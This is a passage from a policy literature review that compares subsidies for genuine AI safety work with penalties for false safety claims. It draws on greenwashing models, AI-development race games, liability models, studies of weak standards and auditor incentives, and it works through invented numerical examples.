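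Another extension suggests that firms with poor financial results have a stronger motive to greenwash. If green projects usually lose money, investors may take a loss as a sign that the firm has been doing good. An unprofitable chatbot company could likewise blame its losses on careful testing. Some of the companies that most need a safety subsidy may therefore also gain the most from a false safety claim, so funders have good reason not to treat a company's losses as evidence of its safety work.

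Chen also considers tying part of a manager's pay to the good that the firm really does. Firms then choose green projects over a wider range of demand, and if the share of pay is large enough, stronger demand never does harm. A conditional subsidy works similarly, because a firm can't earn it with a claim alone.

The model makes penalties look somewhat better than they would be in practice because it assumes that a firm with a project has to describe it, so it can't respond to a fine by staying silent, and that the regulator never fines an honest firm. In the model, a brown firm that stops lying keeps its brown project. The gain comes entirely from green firms that can now expect a proper reward.

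### When buyers can believe a company

Buyers can sometimes discourage false claims without a regulator's help. *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020) models a firm that is either socially responsible (a high type) or not (a low type). The firm announces its type, but nobody can check the announcement. It may later receive a private measurement that reveals its type, such as its greenhouse gas emissions. It can publish the measurement or say it doesn't have one, but it can't alter the measurement.

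A high type publishes its measurement whenever it has one. A low type always claims to have none, because buyers might then mistake it for a high type without a measurement. Whether they do depends on γ, the chance that a firm has a measurement. Buyers can infer little from a missing measurement if measurements are rare, but if nearly every firm has one, a firm without one looks like it is hiding a bad result.

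Suppose that half of all chatbot companies are careful. A hospital would pay 10 for a chatbot from a careful company that says so, 4 for one from a careless company that admits it, and 1 for one from a careless company that lied. When it can't tell, it pays the average of what the chatbot might be worth, weighted by the probabilities. Every careless company claims to be careful as long as γ is no higher than:

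γ* = 1 − (careless share / careful share) × (4 − 1)/(10 − 4) = 0.5

Above this level, some careless companies tell the truth, and more of them do so as γ rises.

| Chance that a company has test results | Careless companies that claim to be careful | Price for a careful company with results | Price for a careful company without results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 4 |

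When test results become common, the expected price for a careful company rises from 6 to 8.8, but the price falls for a careful company that still has no results. In the model, such a company is unlucky, since every company has the same chance of getting a measurement. In practice, a company short of money is more likely to lack results. So as hospitals learn to distrust companies that publish no tests, they may penalize an honest developer that could not afford testing.

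De Bettignies and colleagues tested their model using a 2013 change in UK company law. It required publicly listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but only as far as it was "practical" to obtain the information. The researchers reasoned that more companies would measure their emissions, but that a company could still hide a bad result by claiming that measurement was impractical. Their model predicts that low types would then make weaker claims.

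The study compared UK companies with companies in 15 other European countries from 2005 to 2015. It measured claims using an environmental score out of 100, which a data company compiled from what the companies said about themselves. It counted 2011 as the start of the change because the government's plans were public by then. After that, UK scores rose more slowly than scores elsewhere and were about 5 points lower than the comparison would predict. The gap was about 3 points after adjusting for lasting differences between companies.

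A second test covered 301 UK companies. The median score was 54 for companies that had often published their emissions voluntarily and 27 for those that had rarely done so. After the change, the scores of companies that had rarely published fell relative to the others, as the model predicts if these were mostly low types. However, the researchers sorted the companies by their behaviour from 2010 to 2013, which includes some time after the change had begun.

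These results fit the idea that companies exaggerate less when buyers have reason to expect evidence. But a lower score could also mean that companies had stopped mentioning real work, or were doing less of it. The types in the model are also fixed, so we can't use it to tell whether a low type would ever become a high one. The model does suggest that a government could discourage false safety claims without fining anyone, by making tests so cheap and common that buyers expect to see the results. This would help a constrained developer only if it could afford the tests.

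### Why a government might tolerate empty claims

Many AI companies have published ethical principles that nobody enforces, and governments have often accepted this. *Fugazi regulation for AI* offers a reason why that could be sensible. "Fugazi" is slang for fake, and *Fugazi regulation for AI* (2024), by Papyshev and Chan, uses it for regulation that consists of vague moral principles, with no means of enforcing them or putting them into practice. The paper sets out an economic model in which a government can reasonably prefer this to stricter rules. The argument has three main premises:

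- The government lacks the capacity to tell harmful uses of a technology from benign ones.
- The technology is at an early stage, when the government is uncertain about it but optimistic.
- Some companies may adopt ethical practices even though nobody forces them to.

A simple example shows how the argument could work, using invented numbers that do not come from the paper. Suppose there are 100 AI products, of which 80 each do 10 units of good and 20 each do 25 units of harm. If the government leaves them all alone, the total benefit is 800 − 500 = 300. A regulator that could barely tell good products from harmful ones might block half of the harmful products but also 40 percent of the good ones, for a total of 480 − 250 = 230. Tolerance would then be better, and better still if vague principles led the makers of 5 harmful products to turn them into good ones, which would bring the total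 to 475.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much harm is possible. If each harmful product did 100 units of harm instead of 25, the total would be −1,200 with all products left alone and −520 with the clumsy regulator. The argument therefore suits products that occasionally give bad advice much better than systems that might cause a catastrophe. A better regulator would also change the conclusion. If each harmful product did 25 units of harm, a regulator that blocked 80 percent of the harmful products and 10 percent of the good ones would bring the total to 620.

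The premise about capacity is realistic, because policymakers can see little of developers' testing. But a regulator can check narrow factual claims without knowing whether a chatbot is harmful. The argument is a reasonable case against banning products the government doesn't understand, but it does little to justify letting companies lie about checkable facts.

The premise about timing will weaken as the technology matures. Governments that tolerate false claims will also learn more slowly which uses are dangerous, because they can't rely on a company's account of its tests if it may be fictional.

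The mixed record on the White House commitments suggests that voluntary good practice is possible without enforcement, although some of those companies might have done the same work without making any commitment. Chen's model suggests that tolerating false claims can undermine such practice, because honest companies get almost no extra reward from buyers who care about ethics when false claims carry almost no penalty. The companies that continue would be those that do the work out of conviction or because it saves them money in other ways. A government that hopes for voluntary good practice therefore has a good reason to punish plainly false claims, even if it punishes nothing else.

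### What Chinese companies said about AI and what they spent

If faking is cheaper than real work, companies that are short of money should fake more. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) looked for this pattern in "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI, among about 2,300 companies listed on Chinese stock markets between 2018 and mid-2025. The study measured claims about capability, such as a manufacturer saying it uses large language models, but not claims about safety. It also excluded software and information technology companies, so its results do not describe AI developers.

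The score for claims started with how often a company used 142 AI-related terms in its reports and presentations. An AI model then looked at the accompanying pictures and raised the score if they did not support the text, for example if a company illustrated grand claims with generic images from the internet. On 500 documents that people had also rated, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with theirs.

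The investment score combines three measures: the share of a company's patents that had passed a full examination, the spending on software and data recorded in its accounts, and the share of its wage bill that went to technical staff. The patent and wage measures appear to cover technical work in general, so a company could do well on them without investing in AI.

Wen and Guo labelled a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its claims were in the top 30 percent of its industry and its investment over the next year was in the bottom half. The label applied to 12.4 percent of their observations, which is not good evidence of widespread deception. If claims and investment were unrelated, about 15 percent would meet both conditions by chance, since half of the observations in the top 30 percent for claims would be in the bottom half for investment.

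Companies that talked about AI more than others tended to invest more, but the comparison over time is more informative. When a company talked about AI more than it usually did, it did not invest more over the next year. Among companies that had more difficulty raising money, an increase of one standard deviation in claims was followed by a slight fall in investment, of 0.022 standard deviations, three quarters later. There was no clear relationship among companies that could raise money more easily.

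Wen and Guo suggest that constrained companies use talk as a cheap substitute for investment. This is plausible and fits the models, but the effect is very small, and a shortage of money could explain both halves of the pattern. A company in difficulty might cut its research because it can't pay for it, and talk about AI because it needs new investors. Their index for identifying constrained companies relies on size and age, so other differences between small, young companies and large, old ones could also contribute.

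Exaggeration seemed to bring short-term rewards. An increase of one standard deviation in claims was associated with a share price gain of about 1.3 percent in the days around an earnings announcement. Over 180 days, claims alone brought no reliable gain, and stronger claims were associated with markedly lower returns among the companies labelled as AI washing. But the label depends on what a company invested over the following year, which investors could not have known at the time. So the lower returns may partly reflect companies that ran into trouble and stopped investing, rather than investors discovering the exaggeration.

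If the short-term gain from false claims is real, the market's later loss of trust will not deter a company that badly needs money now, because it can sell shares or borrow while its share price is high. A fine that arrives two years after the claim will fail to deter it for the same reason.

### Credible claims and the money to make them

Defenders of claim penalties can fairly say that punishing false claims both removes them and can make good conduct more worthwhile. In Chen's example, a higher expected penalty made green projects worthwhile again. A careful AI developer that can pay for its tests should benefit in the same way when careless competitors stop falsely claiming to have run tests.

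The disagreement is about developers that can't pay for safety work. One argument is that they could raise the money once penalties made honest claims credible. If an honest claim earns 2 and the work behind it costs 1, a bank or investor should be willing to fund the work, and the developer would need no subsidy. Penalties would then solve the cash shortage at almost no cost to the public.

The difficulty with this argument is that the lender has to pay before the developer has done the testing. A penalty makes it safer to believe a developer that says it has tested its chatbot, but the lender has only a promise to test it. Breaking a sincere promise is not an offence, so the penalty gives the lender little protection. Howell's study of energy grants also suggests that investors often wait for proof. If they had been willing to fund the early work themselves, the grants should have made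 much less difference to a company's chance of raising venture capital.

Penalties can even make the shortage worse, because a developer that has been raising money on exaggerated claims will lose that source of cash. Some constrained developers will therefore have less money for safety work after a crackdown than before. This is no reason to allow the claims, since there is no sign in the Chinese results that companies invest more after talking more.

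A penalty can still reduce the subsidy that a cash-constrained developer needs. Suppose a green firm in Chen's example has only 0.5 in cash. With the expected penalty at 6 and demand at 0.4, it would earn 2 from a project that costs 1, and a funder would have to advance only the missing 0.5. With the expected penalty at 4, the firm's honest claim would earn nothing, so the funder would have to pay the project's full cost.

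## Models that compare rewards with sanctions

No published study appears to compare a subsidy for genuine safety work with a penalty for false safety claims across several types of AI developer. Such a study would need to include developers that are committed to safety and can pay for it, developers that would do the work but lack the money, and opportunists that would rather fake the work than do it. Firms A, B and C in the small model roughly fit these descriptions, but their numbers are invented and they have no competitors.

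The closest published comparison is the follow-up to the computing-price model that Jensen summarised online under the name quevivasbien. It compares a subsidy for certified safety with a conduct penalty for failing an audit. Other models of AI developers also compare rewards and sanctions for conduct, and in one of them developers can break their promises about safety.

### A race in which safety is slow

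*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* uses a race game developed by The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and colleagues. Two developers compete to dominate a market through AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (playing safe) or ignores them (playing unsafe). Playing safe costs c and moves the developer forward one step. Playing unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The finish is W steps away on average.

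The developers also share a market benefit b in each round, in proportion to their speed. The next table shows what a developer earns in one round, with results for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Developer's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

These amounts are tiny compared with B, the prize for finishing first. In most of the paper's examples, B is 10,000 and W is 100. Two safe developers then finish together after 100 rounds and share the prize, so each gains an average of 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes after about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, an average of 150 per round. But a developer that always ignores precautions has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned.

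If this risk is 60 percent, the average earnings per round, including the prize, are:

| Developer's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

A developer earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. But if both play unsafe, each earns 30.8, compared with 51 if both play safe. Adding a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move does not solve the problem.

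The model's 100 developers choose strategies by copying one another rather than by calculation. Each sometimes compares its earnings with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly developers respond to the difference. If β is 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 more, the probability is 73 percent. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

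In a large population, the strategy that tends to take over is the one that earns more on average against an even mix of the two. At a risk of 60 percent, safe developers average 25.8 against such a mix and unsafe ones 45.9, so unsafe development spreads. With s at 1.5, there are three possible situations:

- If the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent, developers earn more when they all play unsafe, and unsafe development spreads.
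- If the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if they all played safe, but unsafe development still spreads.
- If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, they earn more when they all play safe, and safe development spreads.

The paper treats only the middle range as a reason to intervene. That is hard to accept for a dangerous technology, because in the model the reckless developer loses its earnings in a disaster but nobody else is harmed. If a disaster also hurt the public, a risk well below 33 percent could be a good reason to intervene.

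### Slowing rivals down or helping them

The rewards and sanctions in the 2020 paper come from other developers. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. It can instead speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action reduces the safe developer's own speed.

Punishment can work even when it is very wasteful. Suppose a safe developer gives up 1.5 of its own speed to take 1.5 from an unsafe rival. Neither can then finish, so the punisher loses 1 per round on safety precautions and the unsafe developer earns nothing. At a risk of 60 percent, punishers get an average payoff of 25 against an even mix of punishers and unsafe developers, slightly less than the 25.8 of safe developers that never punish. But punishment cuts the unsafe developers' average from 45.9 to 15.4, so punishers can displace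 them.

Punishment causes a different problem when it slows the rival much more than the punisher. Suppose punishing cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the rival's from 1.5 to 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, and its strategy can spread even if the risk of disaster is only 20 percent, when developers would earn more if they all ignored precautions. The paper calls this over-regulation. It is a real loss if a disaster harms only the developer, but the same result could be welcome if a disaster also harms customers.

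In the model, rewards don't cause over-regulation, and they can make safe developers faster than unsafe ones. For example, if two safe developers with a starting speed of 1 each give up 1.5 to add 3 to the other's speed, both move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5. Developers that give these rewards can displace unsafe ones at any risk above 44 percent, whereas safe developers that neither punish nor reward can do so only above 78 percent.

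However, a safe developer does even better by accepting help and giving none, because it moves at speed 4 while the generous developer stands still. Generous developers therefore tend to disappear once they have displaced the unsafe ones, which lets unsafe developers return. In the middle range of risk, punishment reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except when giving a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient even more. When punishers and rewarders are both present, the punishers displace the rewarders, and the result is much like that of punishment alone.

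This is weak evidence against public subsidies. Unlike the generous developer, a government does not have to win the race to keep paying them. The rewards also go only to developers that others have seen playing safe, so they are closer to a conditional subsidy than to a grant for anyone who applies.

The paper recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This is sensible if unnecessary caution is the main danger. A regulator more worried about a catastrophe would prefer sanctions when the risk is unknown, because they work in a wider variety of conditions in the middle range of risk.

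The results barely change if unsafe developers sometimes lose a round's earnings when they are caught, as can happen in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. With the numbers above, an unsafe developer that was caught would lose at most 2.4 in a round, while the prize is worth an average of 150 per round to it. A fine that left the prize untouched would also have to be enormous to matter, and a small developer couldn't pay it.

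Developers in these models play safe in every round or in none, but people may be less consistent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that a developer might start carefully and abandon its precautions after losing ground. If so, a subsidy that helped it keep up would improve safety more than these models predict.

### Punishing only broken promises

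*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) changes the race so that only developers that promised to be safe can face a sanction. This is the race model closest to a claim penalty. Before racing, two developers can agree to play safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Making the agreement may cost a small amount per round.

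| Developer | Promises to play safe? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the rival has promised too, otherwise unsafe; slows a rival that breaks its promise |
| Promise-keeper | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Openly unsafe | No | Always unsafe |
| Quietly safe | No | Always safe |

The cheats' behavior fits the definition of safety-washing, because they never meant to keep their promises. Enforcers punish them in one version of the model, and an outside institution replaces the enforcers in another.

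Openly unsafe developers dominated when the risk was low, enforcers in the lower part of the middle range, and quietly safe developers at higher risks. Han and colleagues regard each of these as the best outcome for its level of risk. Sanctions on every unsafe developer had done worse. Cheap, effective sanctions suppressed risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, and weak ones left too much unsafe development in the middle range.

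The approach succeeds in the middle range because enforcers stop playing safe when a rival refuses to promise, so a developer that refuses loses the benefits of a safe rival. This success is surprising because refusing looks like an easy escape, just as deleting a web page is an easy escape from a claim penalty. At a risk of 60 percent, in an even mix of enforcers and openly unsafe developers, an openly unsafe developer earns 30.8 against either type. An enforcer also earns 30.8 against an openly unsafe rival but 51 against another enforcer, for an average of 40.9 before subtracting the cost of making agreements.

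If enforcers remained safe whatever their rivals did, they would earn only 0.6 against an openly unsafe developer, which would earn 61. The openly unsafe developer would then average 45.9, compared with 25.8 for the enforcer, so developers would do better by refusing to promise. A footnote reports similar safety outcomes when developers that promise always play safe, but the captions of the figures it cites describe a different change, in which the cheats play safe. The claim that sanctions for broken promises still work when enforcers stay safe against unsafe rivals therefore needs better support.

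Retaliation of this kind would be a poor way to discourage silence in practice, because a careful chatbot company would stop testing when its competitor published nothing about safety. Hospitals could apply similar pressure by refusing to buy from a company that makes no specific safety claim. The silent company would then lose sales, and careful companies would not become more dangerous. A claim penalty is therefore more likely to increase safety work if buyers insist on claims that the penalty covers.

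Cheats survived when punishing them was inefficient. If an enforcer gives up 1 unit of speed to take 1 unit from a cheat, the enforcer stops while the cheat continues at 0.5 and still wins the race. An institution doesn't have this problem because it isn't racing. Its sanctions produced much the same results as enforcers' sanctions, but they did less to prevent unsafe development in the middle range when they reduced a cheat's speed by 0.5 instead of 1.

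Broken promises are very easy to detect in the model because a developer's rival learns after each round whether the developer played safe. A hospital can't see whether a chatbot company did. The promise is also about future conduct, so the model doesn't cover a company that describes tests it never ran. The model does show that a penalty limited to dishonest developers can change what they do, provided that staying silent also puts a developer at a disadvantage.

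Institutional checks cost nothing in this model. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) instead treats regulators as a group that may or may not do its job, alongside developers, users and commentators. The commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. Regulators have to pay to punish unsafe developers, and they receive a reward when they catch one whose product people have adopted. If checking costs 1 and a catch is worth 4, a regulator that always catches unsafe developers can expect to gain from checking only when more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. Regulators could therefore stop checking as developers become safer, unless the government also rewards them for checks that find nothing wrong.

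### A fine and a subsidy of equal strength

In the race models, a developer either follows precautions or ignores them. Tsoy models firms that pay a provider for access to its language model and can do further safety training themselves. The firms choose how much safety work to do, which makes it possible to compare a fine with a subsidy of the same strength.

Suppose a firm's product has had a total of K units of effective safety training. Accidents cost the firm's profits Ab/K^β. Here b is the part of the accident cost that training can reduce, A is how strongly the firm's profits respond to its costs, and β is how easily training removes errors. Each unit that the firm adds costs it λ. The firm keeps adding training until the next unit saves only as much as it costs, which happens when βAb/K^(β+1) = λ. Its preferred total is therefore:

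k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm buys only what the provider has not already supplied. If the provider has supplied more than k_m, the firm buys nothing.

A fine for accidents raises b and a subsidy lowers λ. Only the ratio b/λ matters in the formula, so doubling b and halving λ have the same effect on the safety level, k_m. If β is 1, either change multiplies k_m by about 1.41 and reduces the number of accidents by 29 percent. Making both changes would double k_m. If β is one half, either change alone multiplies k_m by 1.59.

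The two policies differ greatly in who does the work and who pays for it. This example uses invented amounts in thousands of dollars and assumes that each dollar of accident costs reduces profits by a dollar. Ab is 400, λ is 4 and β is 1. The provider initially supplies 4 effective units. Its training is less relevant to each firm than the firm's own, so its contribution grows with the square root of the data it collects.

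| Per firm | No policy | Fines double the cost of accidents | Subsidy halves the price of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety training | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Supplied by the provider | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bought by the firm | 6 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Firm's spending on training | 24 | 40.6 | 24.3 |
| Firm's accident costs, including fines | 40 | 56.6 | 28.3 |
| Firm's total cost before access fees | 64 | 97.1 | 52.6 |
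| Effect on public money | 0 | Gains 28.3 | Costs 24.3 |

The fine and the subsidy produce the same level of safety, but the fine costs each firm $33,100 while the subsidy saves it $11,400. Tsoy warns that lower profits could slow the adoption of AI. Slower adoption would be a serious loss where a chatbot helps people who would otherwise get no help, but a benefit where the chatbot does them more harm than good.

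The subsidy also causes the provider to do less. Firms would bring their products up to k_m anyway, so they value the provider's training mainly because it saves them money. When their own training becomes cheaper, the provider's training saves them less, and they pay less for it. In the example, the provider's contribution falls from 4 units to 2, so the funder pays half the price of 12.1 units to gain only 4.1. This is again displacement, but between companies instead of within one. A funder could avoid it by subsidising the provider too. If the provider supplies so much training that firms buy none of their own, the subsidy has to go to the provider to have any effect.

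Fines and subsidies no longer have an equal effect on safety if a firm is short of cash. Suppose one of many firms has only $24,000 to spend on training. Fines make it worth buying 10.1 units, but the firm can still afford only 6, so its safety level stays at 10 and it pays twice as much for accidents. With a discount at the time of purchase, the same $24,000 buys 12 units, and its safety level rises to 14. In Tsoy's model, every firm can pay for any safety work that would be profitable, which is a large part of why a fine and a subsidy look interchangeable.

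Some fines can reduce safety work even when firms have plenty of cash. In an appendix, Tsoy considers making the provider liable for accidents as well. If the new liability includes costs that training can't reduce, AI products become more expensive and firms sell less, so each improvement in safety is worth less to them.

Investment depends on b multiplied by the difference between the highest price customers would pay and unavoidable costs. Suppose that price is 1, unavoidable costs are 0.5 and b is 0.02. The product is (1 − 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.01. If the liability raises b to 0.025 but adds 0.15 to unavoidable costs, the product falls to (1 − 0.65) × 0.025 = 0.00875. With β at 1, firms' preferred level of safety then falls by about 6 percent. Fines that careful firms can't avoid have a similar effect to the wrongful fines in the small model.

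Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would change only the access fees, which the provider would raise to cover it. This is some reassurance for a regulator unsure which of them to hold responsible, but only if the firms and the provider can renegotiate freely.

The main results also assume perfect enforcement, which favours fines, along with identical firms and no catastrophes. Another appendix lets firms' costs differ and finds that firms with more to lose from accidents do more safety training, but it does not repeat the policy comparison. No firm in the model can profit from a false safety claim, because its losses depend on its accidents, not on what it publishes. A fine for publishing a false claim would not appear in the formula for k_m. It could affect safety training only indirectly, for example if more reliable claims led customers to leave careless firms more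 quickly.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

A government could also set a minimum level of safety and penalize any company that falls short. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below k_m has no effect, and a higher one never reduces investment by the firms or the provider. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak minimum can make products less safe if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general-purpose model.

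In one model, a general-purpose developer brings a system to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies share the revenue in proportions they agree on before either invests. In an example with invented numbers, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the companies share equally. Each company pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

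Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit of safety. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8. If the general-purpose developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.8. The general-purpose developer then earns 3.6 without spending anything, so it stops its safety work. The specialist's cost rises from 1 to 3.24, and the finished product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.8.

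| Minimum for general-purpose developer | Minimum for specialist | Safety of finished product | General-purpose developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, a minimum below 1.5 for the specialist has no effect, because the general-purpose developer would lose too much revenue by stopping. A minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. A minimum of 2.2 raises it, but the specialist's profit falls from 3 to zero, while the general-purpose developer's rises from 3 to 4.39. With suitable minimums for both, the product is safer and both companies earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to meet its minimum.

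Laufer and colleagues give an example with one general-purpose developer and three specialists. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses and reduced total safety across all three. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the general-purpose developer prevented this. They found that the problem arises in a wide range of cases, provided that the general-purpose developer would have invested in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. The first condition matters because a general-purpose developer that does no safety work cannot reduce it.

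Tsoy attributes the difference between the results to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining. This is only partly fair, because the companies in that model do bargain over how to divide the revenue. The timing of the bargaining seems to matter more. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on shares before anyone invests, so the general-purpose developer keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it invests less, its customers face higher costs and will pay less for access. A minimum standard can even increase what customers will pay, because access then saves them more safety work.

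So whether a weak standard backfires probably depends on whether contracts reward the general-purpose developer for its safety work. If they don't, a small specialist would have the most to lose. The chatbot company is such a specialist if it builds on another company's language model, and it might have to pay for safety work that the provider used to do. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, one of the three researchers raises a similar concern about the European Union's AI Act, which sets different requirements for general-purpose providers and for companies that build applications. The researcher argues that regulators should ask how requirements for one group will affect the other.

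### How the models compare

The models in the next table leave out developers that want to do safety work but can't pay for it in advance, so they can't show whether subsidies or penalties would work better for such developers.

| Model | Do developers differ? | Can they lie about safety? | Is enforcement perfect? | Which instrument does better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* | Only in strategy | No | Conduct is visible, but punishing it is costly | Usually sanctions at middling risk; rewards if the risk is unknown |
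| Han and colleagues | Only in strategy | Yes, by breaking a promise | Breaches are visible, but sanctions may be weak | Sanctions for broken promises beat sanctions for all unsafe conduct; no subsidies |
| *Media and responsible AI governance* | Only in strategy | Not through explicit claims | No, regulators may choose not to check | Penalties work only if regulators pay to check |
| Tsoy | No, in the main results | No | Yes | Equal effect on safety; fines cut profits and subsidies use public money |
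| Laufer and colleagues | Yes, in role and cost | No | Yes | Minimum standards for both groups; no subsidies |
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* and its follow-up | Yes, in ability and concern about disaster | No | Yes, in the follow-up's audits | Certified subsidies and audit penalties beat general discounts |
| Ille and Sanchez Carrera, on greenwashing | Only in strategy | Yes | No | A subsidy for real work, at the values compared earlier |
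| Chen, on greenwashing | Yes, in the projects open to them | Yes | No | A higher expected penalty for lying; no direct comparison with subsidies |

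## How verification and disclosure make either instrument work

Most of the models compared so far assume that someone can tell real safety work from pretence. A funder must be able to do so before it pays a conditional subsidy, and a regulator before it fines a company for a false claim. Subsidies and fines therefore depend on the same kind of test, and both can do harm when the test is wrong.

### What happens when the test is wrong

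Suppose an auditor examines every company that claims to have evaluated its chatbot. A false pass means approving a company that only pretended to do the evaluation, and a false fail means rejecting one that did it.

| Error | Effect on a conditional subsidy | Effect on a claim penalty |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | Pays a pretender | Lets a pretender escape |
| False fail | Denies an honest company the money | Fines an honest company |

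The small model can show how much these errors matter. As before, p is the chance of catching a pretender and e is the chance of failing an honest company. A company that passes receives the subsidy, s, and a company that fails pays the fine, F. Investing then yields R − C + (1 − e)s − eF, and pretending yields R − k + (1 − p)s − pF. Investing is at least as good if:

C ≤ k + (p − e)(s + F)

The difference p − e measures how well the test separates honest companies from pretenders, and it multiplies both the subsidy and the fine. For Firm B, real work costs $90,000 and pretending costs $10,000, so (p − e)(s + F) must be at least $80,000.

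| Pretenders caught | Honest companies failed | Subsidy and fine needed, combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $80,000 |
| 70% | 10% | $133,000 |
| 50% | 40% | $800,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |

Which error matters more depends on the instrument. Wrongful fines can lead an honest company to stay silent, as in the small model, but a subsidy with the same error rate would still leave it better off than no subsidy. False passes are the bigger worry for a funder, because each one means paying a company that only pretended to do the work, which makes pretending more attractive. An auditor can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so it makes sense to require stronger proof of real work before paying a grant and stronger proof of pretence before imposing a fine.

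Wrongly failing verification can also ruin a poor company that borrowed to pay for the work and expected to repay the loan with a grant. A wealthy company can correct the mistake and apply again. A funder that wants to reach developers with little money would therefore need to offer a quick and cheap appeal.

### Making companies bet on their own tests

A regulator can sometimes get good results from a noisy test by using what companies know about themselves. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can keep out every company that fails a standard without losing any that meet it. In their scheme, a company pays to enter the market, and what it may earn there depends on how its system performs on a sample of test cases.

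Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot must handle more than 80 percent of dangerous conversations safely to meet a standard. A company pays $50,000 to enter. The auditor picks one dangerous conversation at random, and the company receives $62,500 if the chatbot handles it safely and nothing otherwise. A company whose chatbot succeeds 90 percent of the time expects to receive $56,250, so it enters. A company whose chatbot succeeds 70 percent of the time expects only $43,750, so it doesn't. A single conversation is a very poor measure of quality, but the scheme separates the two companies because each knows how often its own chatbot succeeds.

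The chatbot company with $50,000 might still refuse, because it would have a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If the auditor instead picked 100 conversations and let the company earn $625 for each safe reply, the expected earnings would be the same but the chance of a loss would be well below 1 percent. Longer tests are therefore especially valuable to honest companies that can't survive bad luck. The scheme also assumes that companies know how good their systems are, and a company that has never tested its chatbot may not know this.

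Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of failing results includes its own boundary and mixing two failing systems always produces another failing system. Many checklists violate the second condition. Suppose a chatbot must handle at least 75 percent of conversations safely in both English and Spanish. One model scores 95 percent in English and 60 percent in Spanish, while another has the opposite scores. Both fail, but a company that sends each user to one of the two at random scores 77.5 percent in both languages and passes. The regulator must either accept the mixture or set terms that also drive out some companies that meet the standard.

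Singh and colleagues treat the mixture as evasion because the company has not improved either model. That seems a little harsh in this example, since users in both languages get the required average. But the result suggests that a list of separate requirements can be harder to enforce than one overall score.

### Why a bounty for auditors fails

Auditors also respond to how they are paid. *Both eyes open* models 50 AI companies and 50 private auditors. A good auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a poor one catches none. Good auditing costs more than companies will pay, so a good auditor loses 1 unit per company while a poor one breaks even. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones, but companies know which kind they have before deciding how to behave. They can always develop safely, never develop safely, or develop safely only under a good auditor.

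Auditing matters because it changes which strategy pays. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. If the risk of disaster is 60 percent and an uncaught unsafe company moves at 1.5 times the safe speed, poor auditing gives safe companies average earnings of 24 against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, and gives unsafe companies 45. Good auditing changes these figures to about 44 and 35. (One entry in the published payoff table omits the speed advantage of 1.5, but safe companies come out ahead under good auditing with or without it.)

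A government might try to encourage good auditing by paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. This avoids paying for useless audits. But once companies learn to behave under good auditors, those auditors have nobody to catch. They lose money, however large the bounty, and stop investing in good methods, so the companies go back to developing unsafely.

The proposed alternative, the "vigilant" incentive, pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if the auditor missed an unsafe company. In effect, it rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behavior rather than for catching it. The next table shows what an auditor earns per company when the bounty or payment is 1.2.

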